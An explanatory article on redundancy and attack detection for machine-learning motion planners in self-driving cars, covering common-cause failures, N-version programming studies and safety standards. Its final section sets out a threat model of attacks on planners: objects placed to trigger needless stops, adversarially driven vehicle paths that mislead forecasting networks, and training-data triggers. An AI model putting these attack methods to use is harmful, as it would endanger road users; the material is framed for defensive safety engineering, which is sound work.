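# Redundancy and attack detection for machine-learning motion planners in self-driving vehicles

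## What a motion planner does and what redundancy means

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that computes where the car should be over the next few seconds and how fast it should be going at each moment. Its output is a trajectory, a short list of future positions with times attached. The steering, motor and brakes follow that list until the planner supplies a new one. Engineers long wrote planners by hand, as rules and optimisation problems, but in many cars the planner is now a neural network. Safety engineers cannot read a network line by line, and a second copy of it adds much less safety than a second brake circuit does.

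One example car recurs from here on. It drives through a city at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 30 m behind a van going at the same speed. Its planner runs ten times a second, so the car travels 1.5 m in each run, or planning cycle. A trajectory that reaches 4 seconds ahead covers 60 m, twice the gap to the van, so nearly every plan depends on an assumption about what the van will do. Braking firmly at 6 m/s², the car needs 2.5 seconds and about 19 m to stop.

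### Between perception and control

*Transitioning from Rule-Based to ML-Powered Motion Planning* (Hu, 2025) describes the traditional arrangement from the point of view of Motional, a company that develops driverless cars. A perception module finds objects in camera, radar and laser data. Tracking links those objects from one moment to the next, and prediction forecasts where each will go. The planner then produces a trajectory, which a controller turns into steering angles and braking or acceleration commands.

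*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three layers: choosing a route to the destination, choosing a manoeuvre (such as staying behind a van or changing lane), and motion planning, which turns the manoeuvre into a trajectory the car can physically drive.

Look (2026), in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, fitted hand-written planners into an existing driving model. The planners received the surrounding vehicles with a 6-second forecast for each, a mask of the drivable area, the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate, and a navigation command (left, right or straight). They returned six waypoints half a second apart.

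Hu's main complaints about the chain are that each module passes on only what its engineers chose, and that small errors at the start grow on the way to the planner. He is arguing for his company's replacement product, but both complaints are common in the field.

### Three kinds of planner

A rule-based planner searches through possible trajectories. One of the sixteen that Look built, a lattice planner, generates many candidate curves with different sideways offsets, durations and final speeds. It discards those forecast to end in a collision, scores the rest on comfort, speed and closeness to other vehicles, and returns the one with the best score. Behind the van, some candidates follow, some stop and some swing out to the left. If the car does something odd, an engineer can look up every candidate's score to find out why the planner chose that curve.

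Some learned planners, such as Diffusion Planner, keep the same inputs, a list of objects and a map, and replace only the search. Diffusion Planner refines random noise step by step into a trajectory, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that the same network also forecasts how neighbouring vehicles will move. Look collected published scores for a set of hard scenarios with reactive traffic on nuPlan, a simulation benchmark that gives every planner the true positions of all objects. Diffusion Planner alone scores 69.2 out of 100, the rule-based PDM-Closed scores 75.2, and Diffusion Planner with a rule-based refinement step scores 82.0. The purely learned planner scores lower than PDM-Closed even though researchers picked these scenarios because PDM-Closed does badly on them.

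End-to-end models start from the sensor data. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system that developers optimise as a whole, from driving inputs to driving outputs, for the final driving task. The output may be steering and throttle, waypoints or a full trajectory. An end-to-end model can still contain recognisable parts. UniAD, a widely used research model, has parts for tracking, mapping and forecasting, all organised to support the final plan.

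Older, rule-based planners can still compete with learned ones, though a good deal depends on which rules they use. Look tested this by freezing UniAD's perception and replacing only its planner. The tests ran in HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator, meaning that the car's actions change what it meets next. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100. Of the sixteen textbook planners that replaced it, nine scored higher, the best reaching 41.8, and seven scored lower. WA-JEPA, a newer learned model, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios.

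### How DrivoR picks a trajectory

*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes DrivoR, an end-to-end model from valeo.ai, the research lab of the car-parts supplier Valeo. The model is small, with roughly 40 million parameters, and simple enough to follow from input to output.

A vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates the patches to one another, compresses the view from each of four cameras into 16 vectors called registers. The rest of the model works from the resulting 64 vectors. The model contains no list of objects and represents the van ahead only as a pattern in those numbers.

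A first decoder combines the 64 vectors with the car's own speed, acceleration and driving command and produces 64 candidate trajectories. Each is a series of poses (x, y, θ), meaning distance ahead, distance to the side and heading. On the benchmark NAVSIM a trajectory lasts 4 seconds with a pose every half second. In training, only the candidate closest to what the human driver actually did receives a correction:

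loss = minᵢ ‖τᵢ − τ̂‖₁

Here τᵢ is a candidate and τ̂ is the human trajectory. The correction does not apply to the other 63 candidates, so they can cover different manoeuvres. In validation runs, this spread raised the score from 80.1 with a single candidate to 90.0 with 64, but doubling the number to 128 added nothing.

A second decoder then scores the candidates. It receives the finished trajectories without the first decoder's internal state, goes back to the 64 scene vectors, and predicts six sub-scores: no at-fault collision (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), driving in the right direction, time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C). With the standard NAVSIM weights, in which direction counts for nothing, the total is

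score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

and the car drives the candidate with the highest total. A zero for collision or drivable area wipes out the whole score, while the terms in the bracket trade off against each other.

Suppose the van brakes. In an example with invented numbers, a candidate that holds its speed might get NC 0.6, DAC 1, TTC 0.3, EP 1 and C 1, for a total of 0.43. One that brakes might get NC 0.99, DAC 1, TTC 0.95, EP 0.6 and C 0.8, for a total of 0.77, so the planner chooses it. But NC, the collision score, is also a network's prediction. Nothing in DrivoR measures the distance between the planned path and the van, so NC can be wrong if the scene vectors misrepresent the van.

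An engineer can change the weights after training to make the car more cautious. Computing speed is a harder problem. One pass takes 110 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, without special acceleration. That is slightly longer than the example car's whole planning cycle, and image processing takes up 107 of those milliseconds.

DrivoR scores 93.7 on NAVSIM, close to the human drivers' 94.8, but this is doubtful evidence of how well it reacts to a van. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) replaced the planner's camera view with stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place, which contain the road but none of the current traffic. After some further training, DrivoR still scored 91.1. This result reflects the benchmark more than DrivoR, since the same substitution lowered scores far more on closed-loop tests. DrivoR itself scored 35.7 on HUGSIM,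 a closed-loop test, in an environment it had never trained on.

### Redundancy, diversity and common causes

Redundancy means having more ways to perform a function than are needed, so that the function can continue if one fails. Diversity means that those ways differ in design, so that they are unlikely to all contain the same mistake. A common-cause failure is the failure of several of them at once from a single cause.

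Aviation has the best-documented example. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by the Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes flight controls in which computers and electrical signals replace the mechanical linkage between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Each computer has two halves with separate processors and different software. One half commands the control surface and the other monitors it, and if their results diverge significantly, the computer cuts off its own outputs. On the A340-600, any one of four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch, and when the active one drops out, the next takes over almost at once. Three computers would meet the safety target, but the A340-600 has a fourth so that an airline can take off with one broken.

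The four computers are also of two types, with different specifications and software, and the secondary type is deliberately simpler. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. Both computers of one type shut down because a batch of them contained a component that could not tolerate the specified temperature. Traverse and colleagues count this as a case in which using dissimilar computers proved worthwhile.

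The benefit of redundancy depends heavily on whether the sensors fail independently. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, gives a simplified example. A camera, a laser scanner and a radar each watch for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them report one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, so a cautious estimate of their miss probabilities is 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Showing this by testing the complete car would take around 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters.

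All of that reduction comes from multiplying the probabilities, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray made two of them fail together in one encounter out of 10,000, spray alone would contribute a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, about nine times the calculated total.

What should happen after a failure needs its own vocabulary, and the car industry has used it loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that ISO 26262, the main automotive safety standard, does not define the usual terms, and proposed definitions:

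- A fail-safe system stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk.
- A fail-operational system carries on at full performance.
- A fail-degraded system carries on with reduced performance, still safely. Many other authors count this as fail-operational.

Each label applies only to a particular combination of faults at a particular level of the system. A single Airbus computer is fail-safe because it goes silent when it fails, while the set of four is fail-operational if one fails because another does the same work.

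The level matters for the example car because its planner cannot simply stop producing trajectories at 15 m/s. Within a few seconds the last trajectory would run out and nothing would be steering. A fallback has to keep planning for at least the 2.5 seconds of a hard stop, and for longer if the car is to reach the roadside. The action it carries out is a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The fallback need not be a second complete system, since stopping in lane requires much less than finishing the trip. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) points out that partial and asymmetric redundancy can preserve the capabilities a car needs after a fault, and that the hardware required depends on what the car still has to do.

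### Faults, performance limits and attacks

Three safety standards cover most of this subject. ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure and controllability to derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least strict, to D, the strictest; below A is QM, for which ordinary quality management is enough (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). ISO 21448 covers what *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls "correct but inadequate function", where the behaviour is unsafe even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to components that use AI.

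Werling and colleagues illustrate the levels with a lane-keeping assistant. No driver can hold the car against an extreme steering torque, so preventing one is an ASIL D task, and a simple limiter does it. A gentle drift out of the lane usually rates only QM, because the driver will correct it. Take the driver away and that relief goes too, which pushes strict requirements onto perception and planning. (ISO 26262 does allow engineers to split a strict requirement between independent components, a step called ASIL decomposition.)

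A random fault hits hardware at an unpredictable moment. In November 2025, after an incident on a JetBlue flight, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in A320-family jets (Kammel and Philip, 2025, *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident*). The data were critical to the flight controls, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. An identical second computer is a good defence against this kind of fault, because radiation is unlikely to corrupt the same data in both computers at the same instant. However, about 6,000 aircraft shared the susceptibility, and only the timing of the fault was random.

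An identical copy of a planner does not help against a performance limit. In one of the runs by Look, a car stands still 20 m ahead, and UniAD's planner keeps driving and hits it after 4 seconds. No component has failed. A duplicate with the same input would produce the same trajectory and the same crash, whereas the best textbook planner, using the same perception output, passes the car on the left. Diversity is only a partial remedy, though. The textbook planner completed the route in 31 of the 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car. Engineers also cannot expect to remove performance limits one by one, as they would software bugs. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 m. Enough testing will always turn up violations, so the safety argument has to be statistical.

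Miss rates from ordinary traffic are also a poor guide to how often a planner will fail under deliberate attack. An attacker might put a pattern on the van's rear doors that the model misreads, or alter the network before it reaches the car. The attacker looks for the rare input on which the planner fails and can use it again on every car with the same model. Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities means little when an attacker is searching for an input that defeats both. Diversity still makes that search harder, and Traverse and colleagues remark that their measures against faults also give some protection against attacks, on top of conventional security. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering for cars.

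A learned planner needs two different components. A checker tests whether a proposed trajectory is dangerous, whatever the reason, while an attack detector looks for signs that someone has manipulated the planner or its inputs. If the checker uses the same cameras as the planner to locate a van, a pattern that hides the van from the planner may also hide it from the checker.

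## Working out what redundancy a learned planner lacks

A checker that shares the planner's cameras is one example of two channels that tend to fail at the same moment, and such channels add much less safety than their separate failure rates suggest. A channel is one complete route from input to decision that can work without the others. Before adding anything to the example car, its engineer needs to know how much safety independent channels add, and how fast that gain disappears when they share a weakness.

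### The arithmetic of two out of three

BMW's pedestrian example, in which the car brakes if at least two of three sensors report someone, is small enough to work through by hand. Werling and colleagues estimate each sensor's miss probability from its test record:

p = (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 prevent a sensor with a clean record from getting a failure probability of zero. For BMW's 1,000 encounters, the formula gives p₁ ≈ 0.001, p₂ ≈ 0.002 and p₃ ≈ 0.003. The vote goes wrong when two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If the misses are independent, the probability of that is

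p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

where the last term corrects for counting a triple miss three times. To reach this figure by testing the whole car, the same formula requires about 91,000 encounters without a single miss. The vote also works in the other direction: one sensor that reports a pedestrian who is not there cannot trigger an emergency stop.

Some targets cannot be verified in practice without this kind of saving. In another of BMW's examples, a stopped car partly blocks the lane, and the system may fail in at most 5 of every 10 million such situations. Showing that directly would take about two million trials with no failure. The situation comes up about once in 50 hours of driving, so neither road driving nor a test track could provide that many trials.

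Now suppose that some failures have a common cause. Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each channel's failures takes out the other channels as well. Take three sensors that each miss 0.002 of pedestrians, with β = 5%:

- shared misses: 0.05 × 0.002 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁴
- separate misses that happen to coincide: 3 × (0.95 × 0.002)² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If one failure in twenty is shared (β = 5%), the system is about ten times as likely to fail as it would be if failures were independent. Even β = 0.5% would nearly double the probability of failure.

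Ordinary testing will not reveal β. At these rates, 1,000 encounters would contain 0.1 shared misses on average, so the record would probably look the same whether β was 5% or zero. Showing by test alone that shared misses stay below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ takes about 91,000 encounters, which is the amount of testing that redundancy was supposed to avoid. The hundredfold reduction in testing therefore rests on an engineering argument that the sensors fail independently, and the 1,000 encounters provide very little evidence for it. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that dependence is hard to estimate from rare failures. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) states that engineers can validate redundant channels separately only if an analysis rules out shared failure modes or the statistical model includes them.

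BMW's framework calls for independent training data for the radar, laser and camera channels, and for a search for errors in the training tools. It also models conditions that affect several channels at once, even weakly. In a simulation of the blocked lane, with invented numbers, all three sensors detected the blockage later at higher speeds, and the car also needed more distance to brake. The rate of severe injury from this scenario alone was about seven times the rate for human drivers in all situations. The remedy in the example is to limit how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. Adding a fourth sensor that also detects later at higher speeds would have helped much less.

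### What happened when people tested independence

N-version programming runs N versions of a program, each written by different people, on the same input and takes the majority answer. Software engineers once hoped that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they did.

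Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each version ran on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from a well-tested reference program's.

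Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs (a figure implied by the published test statistic). They failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. The shared faults all involved students from both universities. For instance, some students tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. One program with this omission failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37 of the same inputs. Knight and Leveson attributed the omission to a weak grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear on the point.

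Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students objected that the student programmers had followed no disciplined development process, that the testing was limited and that the program was small. In their own experiment, which used a stricter process, they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that this is the wrong thing to count. Voting fails when programs fail together, and they had found that different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The critics' experiment did not test whether failures were independent. A NASA-led study tested this on 20 programs written by a method close to the critics' and also rejected independence.

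The reply seems convincing on independence. It is less clear how large the effect would be in industrial software, because students wrote these programs, each about 550 lines long, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had tested. The reply also reports that a single version failed on 0.0007 of inputs on average and a voting group of three on 0.00004, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed on roughly 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015 of inputs, which is lower by a further factor of 27.

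### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the original specification and 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million inputs.

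On average a single program failed on 387.44 of the million inputs. The team then formed every possible group of three, 17,296 in all, and took majority votes. The average fell to 130.99. For comparison, a group of three independent programs, each with the average failure rate, would lose the vote with probability

3 × (387.44 / 10⁶)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

or 0.45 failures per million inputs. The measured figure is about 290 times higher.

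Nearly all of the difference seems to come from one group of programs. The published counts are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A majority vote fails on all 419 for any trio that includes at least two of those 18. There are 5,406 such trios, or 31% of the total, so the group would account for an average of about 131 failures per trio. The most common mistake was computing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in programs written in Python, Rust and Pascal. Among pairs of failing programs written in different languages, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

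Ron and colleagues nevertheless count the result in favour of N-version programming, with some justification. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting is very good at removing a mistake that only one program makes, but it can't remove one that most of the voters share, and their agreement may make that mistake harder to notice.

### Several versions of a learned model

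Neural networks for perception show a similar pattern. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) drove a simulated car through a town and collected 2,000 images from each of five forward-facing cameras. They compared two ways of adding versions: running more detection models on the same camera, and feeding more cameras into the same model. The table gives the share of objects, counting false detections as objects, on which every version was wrong.

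| Versions | Different models, one camera | One model, different cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 19.4% |
| 2 | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 9.7% |

Using different models helps more than using different cameras, but even the first added model's errors are far from independent of the original's. With two models, at least one was wrong on 27.5% of objects and both were wrong on 9.6%, so their error rates add up to about 37%. Independent errors with that sum would coincide on at most 18.5% × 18.5% ≈ 3.4% of objects, and the measured overlap is almost three times that. The overlap also depends on the kind of model added, since both models were wrong on 15.6% of objects when the first detector, YOLOv8n, was paired with an older member of the same family, but on 7.8% when it was paired with FCOS, which has a different design.

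These percentages are also a best case, because they count an object as covered if any version got it right, and a real car has to decide which version to believe. On mean average precision, a standard accuracy score from 0 to 1, the best majority vote as models were added scored 0.609. The best single model scored 0.588 without any voting. With five cameras and one model, the majority vote scored 0.374, compared with 0.522 for the centre camera alone. (That comparison is harsh on the outer cameras, since the scoring used only what the centre camera could see.)

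Language models are a more extreme case of the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but when models were wrong they mostly picked the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 13% expected by chance. The overlap was larger between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

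Exam questions are very different from driving, so it would be a mistake to apply these percentages to planners. Still, the trend is a reason not to assume that two planners become more independent as each improves, because good planners might fail on the same few hard scenes.

### Why a learned planner supplies no second channel

DrivoR proposes 64 trajectories, which usefully gives the car other manoeuvres to choose from if one is bad. However, these trajectories don't provide redundancy in locating the van, because they all come from one set of network weights, and both the trajectories and their scores depend on the same scene vectors. If those vectors misrepresent the van, the planner may propose 64 trajectories that drive into it and rate several of them as safe.

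Training several planners and combining them into an ensemble is better but usually not enough. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes three situations in which separate models make correlated errors: they learned from the same dataset, they have the same architecture and overlapping inputs, or developers adapted them from the same foundation model (a large general-purpose network). An ensemble that one company trains on its own driving data could easily fit all three. If the recordings contain no van with a ladder sticking out behind it, none of the planners has learned to leave room for the ladder, even if each network started training from a different random point.

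It is also unclear what the members of an ensemble would vote on. The launch program had 241 outputs with exactly one correct value each, so a voter could compare them directly. No document defines the correct trajectory for every street scene, and two good planners can reasonably choose different ones. When the van brakes, one might stop behind it and another might pass on the left. Averaging the two trajectories could send the car into the van's left rear corner. Voting on whether a trajectory is safe makes more sense than voting on which trajectory is right, but it requires a definition of "safe" and a source for the van's position.

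The missing specification also makes safety analysis harder. An engineer can analyze a conventional program by asking what happens if it violates each requirement, but in a learned planner, training data largely takes the place of requirements. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore extends an established hazard analysis method to data preparation, training and deployment, and to the model's internal layers. This can help an engineer find hazards, but it does not add anything to the car that can act when one occurs.

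End-to-end training also removes intermediate outputs that engineers could use for cross-checks. In a modular system, the perception module sends the planner a list of objects, which an engineer can compare with the radar data. If the list shows an empty lane but the radar detects something solid 30 m ahead, the car has a warning before it starts planning. DrivoR produces no such list, and the finished trajectory is the only interface an engineer can interpret. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues for fewer and larger models, but also describes a separate validation layer that monitors the proposed trajectories.

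Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose restoring redundancy inside the network by using separate encoders for camera, laser and other data, all feeding one shared internal representation. If one sensor degrades, the others still supply information, which could help when a lens is dirty. But everything after the encoders, including the part that produces driving commands, exists only once. In the implementation they sketch, the laser data goes through the same vision transformer as the camera image, so the single point of failure begins almost at the sensors. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work, and without it their comparison with the redundancy rules of ISO 26262 is only an analogy.

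### ASIL decomposition

Those rules determine how far an engineer may count a second channel toward a safety requirement. ASIL decomposition splits a strict requirement so that two elements developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement. This can save money because developing to ASIL D takes much more work. The main conditions are that the elements are sufficiently independent and that each one "shall comply with the initial safety requirement" by itself.

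The second condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose the requirement is that the example car does not hit the vehicle in front, and the two elements are the learned planner and a radar-based emergency brake. The planner must meet the requirement with the radar brake switched off, and the radar brake must meet it whatever the planner does. Decomposition is meant for two elements that would each be adequate if they contained no faults, not for building one adequate element out of two that regularly miss things.

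None of BMW's own sensor channels meets the requirement alone, because each occasionally misses an object even when its software works exactly as written. Werling and colleagues therefore keep every channel at the original level, although the vote would mask a software bug in any one of them. They regard this as a limitation of the standard and suggest a numerical analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. The industry would first have to agree on the assumptions for that analysis, perhaps in a revised standard.

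ISO 26262 also permits an uneven split, in which one element meets the whole safety requirement at the full integrity level and the other needs only ordinary quality management. In practice, a learned planner would be the second element. It would receive no safety credit, so the checker and fallback would have to prevent the collision by themselves. This is difficult because they would also have to detect the van. A checker that takes its object list from the planner's own perception does not meet this requirement, even if its geometry is flawless.

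### How much credit imperfect diversity deserves

A second channel is still useful. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) reviewed the Knight and Leveson data and results from a programming competition with thousands of entrants. They concluded that diverse systems reduce the probability of failure by one or two orders of magnitude on average. This is a smaller reduction than if the channels failed independently, but few other measures achieve as much.

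Suppose the learned planner fails to react to a stopping vehicle once in 1,000 times, and a radar brake fails twice in 1,000 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together 2 times in a million. If 5% of the planner's failures also defeat the radar brake, both fail about 50 times in a million. That is 25 times the rate calculated by assuming independence, but still a twentieth of the planner's own failure rate. So the engineer should install the radar brake, but the assessor should reject a safety case based on 2 in a million. The safety case should use a measured rate of joint failure, or a deliberately pessimistic β until there is enough data to measure that rate.

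A second channel has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that diversity can add complexity and give attackers more to attack. Two channels can also disagree, with no way to tell which is right. The experimental golf cart in their project measures distance with both a laser scanner and a stereo camera. Because the cart has no third channel to settle a disagreement, its engineers chose to trust the laser scanner and use the camera as a check.

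Retraining can also invalidate the credit given for redundancy. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic and then retrained it with more data. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the new version misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that the old version had classified correctly. This is a net improvement for a single network, but in a redundant system the 784 cases might include some that the other channel also gets wrong. Nobody has shown that this happens in cars, but average accuracy would not reveal it, so engineers have to measure joint failures again after every retraining.

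### An audit of what two channels share

Suppose the engineer of the example car proposes a second channel, in which radar and a laser scanner detect obstacles and a simple hand-written planner brakes in lane. The audit below lists what this channel could still have in common with an end-to-end model that runs on four cameras, even though the two look very different. For each item they share, the engineer has to either remove the sharing or include a probability of joint failure in the safety calculation.

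| Possible shared cause | How it could defeat both channels | What to look for in the example car |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and hazard list | Both teams leave out the same situation | Does either channel expect a load to fall off the van? |
| Training data and labels | Both networks have the same gaps | Did the laser detector learn from the same drives as the planner, or from labels made with the camera images? |
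| Pretrained networks and architecture | Both inherit the same blind spots | Do the two channels contain parts adapted from one foundation model? |
| Development tools | One error in a training or conversion tool enters both | Which tools touch both channels, and who tested them? |
| Sensor mounting | One impact, or one patch of dirt, affects several sensors | Do a camera and the laser scanner sit behind the same window? |
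| Speed, clock, calibration and map | Both compute the wrong gap or stopping distance | Where does each channel get the car's own speed? |
| Computer, power and cooling | One hardware failure silences both | Can the second channel still brake if the main computer overheats? |
| Weather, light and speed | Each channel weakens in the same conditions | How often do both miss a vehicle in heavy spray at 15 m/s? |
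| Parts after the decision | Two correct decisions pass through one broken part | What happens if the switch between the channels fails, or the brakes do? |
| Updates and retraining | A change to one channel exposes a weakness in the other | Does every release repeat the joint tests? |
| People and test scenarios | Both channels pass because nobody tried the hard case | Did the same team write both sets of tests? |
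| Access for an attacker | One break-in, or one altered object on the road, reaches both | Do both channels accept software from the same update server? |

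## Deciding which attacks the planner must withstand

Unlike the other shared causes in the audit, attackers choose when and where the failure happens. No planner can withstand every attack. Someone who drives a lorry into the example car, for instance, will damage it whatever its software does. The engineer therefore writes a threat model to specify what an attacker can reach, what the attacker wants and which attacks the car must survive.

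The harm from an attack may be a collision, a needless stop or a diversion, in which the car goes somewhere it shouldn't, such as off the road or past its turning. The attacker's access to the network also matters. An attacker with full access has the network's weights and can calculate which change to the input does the most damage. One with query access can only try inputs and watch the outputs. Some attackers, such as a person standing on the pavement, may have neither kind of access.

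*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, sorts attacks by the layer of the system they hit, such as perception or planning. For a single car, sorting them by the access an attacker needs is more useful, because access determines who could attack and what might keep them out.

| What the attacker can reach | What the attacker alters | Harm sought | Trace left for a defender |
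|---|---|---|---|
| The public street | Ordinary objects beside the road or on the car | Needless stop, diversion | The objects appear in the sensor recordings, and a rule-based planner's log gives the reason for the stop |
| The street, with one or more vehicles | How those vehicles move | Collision, needless braking, diversion | Recorded movements, and forecasts that keep turning out wrong for the same vehicle |
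| The street, with a copy of the model | The appearance of a vehicle or another surface | Collision | An odd pattern in the image, and cameras that disagree with the radar |
| The camera feed inside the car | The images themselves | Collision, diversion | Little that a person could see in the image, but possibly signs of a break-in and disagreement with the radar |
| The car's internal network | The car's reported position, or when the report arrives | Collision, needless stop | Late messages, or a position that does not fit the wheel speed and steering |
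| The training data | Examples from which the model learns | Collision or sudden braking when a trigger appears | Altered examples in the dataset, and often nothing unusual in the car until the trigger appears |

The last column lists places to look. A careful attacker may leave less than this.

### Ordinary objects and other road users

Some attacks on a planner can be carried out with only a cardboard box. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlanFuzz, a program that helps developers find such attacks before anyone else does, and tests it on the planners in two open-source driving systems, Apollo (versions 3.0 and 5.0) and Autoware. PlanFuzz uses the planner's source code, but the attacker in the threat model doesn't need it. The attacker can leave objects at the roadside, park a bicycle, walk or drive, without touching the car's software.

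Stopping for a box in the middle of the lane is correct, so the search needs a definition of a wrong stop. Wan and colleagues wrote rules for this, for example that the car should keep going if every object is outside its lane. PlanFuzz then tries arrangements of objects that respect the rules and keeps those that bring the code closer to changing its decision. PlanFuzz found nine flaws, seven in Apollo and two in Autoware. Seven of the nine can make the car stop permanently, one prevents a lane change that the route requires, and one causes an emergency stop.

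Most of the flaws come from too much caution. Apollo keeps 0.4 m clear of stationary objects and treats the lane as blocked if the remaining width is less than the car's own 2.11 m. On a narrow street, the margins around objects outside the lane can reach so far into it that Apollo treats an empty lane as blocked. Autoware's margin is 1.2 m, so the same thing can happen on wider roads. Apollo also adds bicycles parked near a stop sign to its list of road users who arrived first, then waits for them to leave. Wan and colleagues reproduced three of the flaws in the LGSVL driving simulator with the complete driving software running, including perception.

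All of these planners are hand-written, so replacing a learned planner with rules would not remove the problem, and a hand-written fallback could have the same kind of flaw. Shrinking the margins is not an easy remedy either, because the car would pass closer to everything, including parked cars whose doors may open.

In 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They had no access to the software, yet the cars stood still until someone removed the cone. Outsiders can't easily tell whether perception, the planner or a separate monitor kept the cars still. Stopping was arguably right, since a car with an unknown object on its bonnet shouldn't drive off, so making the planner less likely to stop would be a poor defence against this attack.

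An earlier incident, which involved no attacker, looks more like a planning flaw. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that stopped for more than 10 minutes because of cones that were not blocking its way. They suspect the planner because the display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, but Waymo had not published a cause. The car asked for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a road crew eventually had to come.

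An attacker with a vehicle can also distort the planner's forecasts. Many planners forecast where each nearby vehicle will go from how it has just moved, so driving a slightly unusual path can mislead them. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) calculated such paths with full access to two forecasting networks, AgentFormer and Trajectron++, and included only paths a real car could drive. The attack raised forecast errors by more than 50% on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. In simulation, it could make a car that planned from these forecasts leave the road or hit another vehicle.

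*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires only a yes-or-no answer on whether each path it tries makes the forecast go wrong in the intended way. On recorded drives, it made the networks misread a vehicle's intention, for example by predicting a turn, in 41% to 81% of attempts, with shifts of less than 0.45 m in the vehicle's path. The van ahead of the example car could drift that far within its lane without anyone noticing. But the method tests many variants of the same moment and compares each forecast with what the vehicle did next. A recording makes both possible. An attacker in live traffic would have to prepare the path on a copy of the model and hope the scene unfolds as expected.

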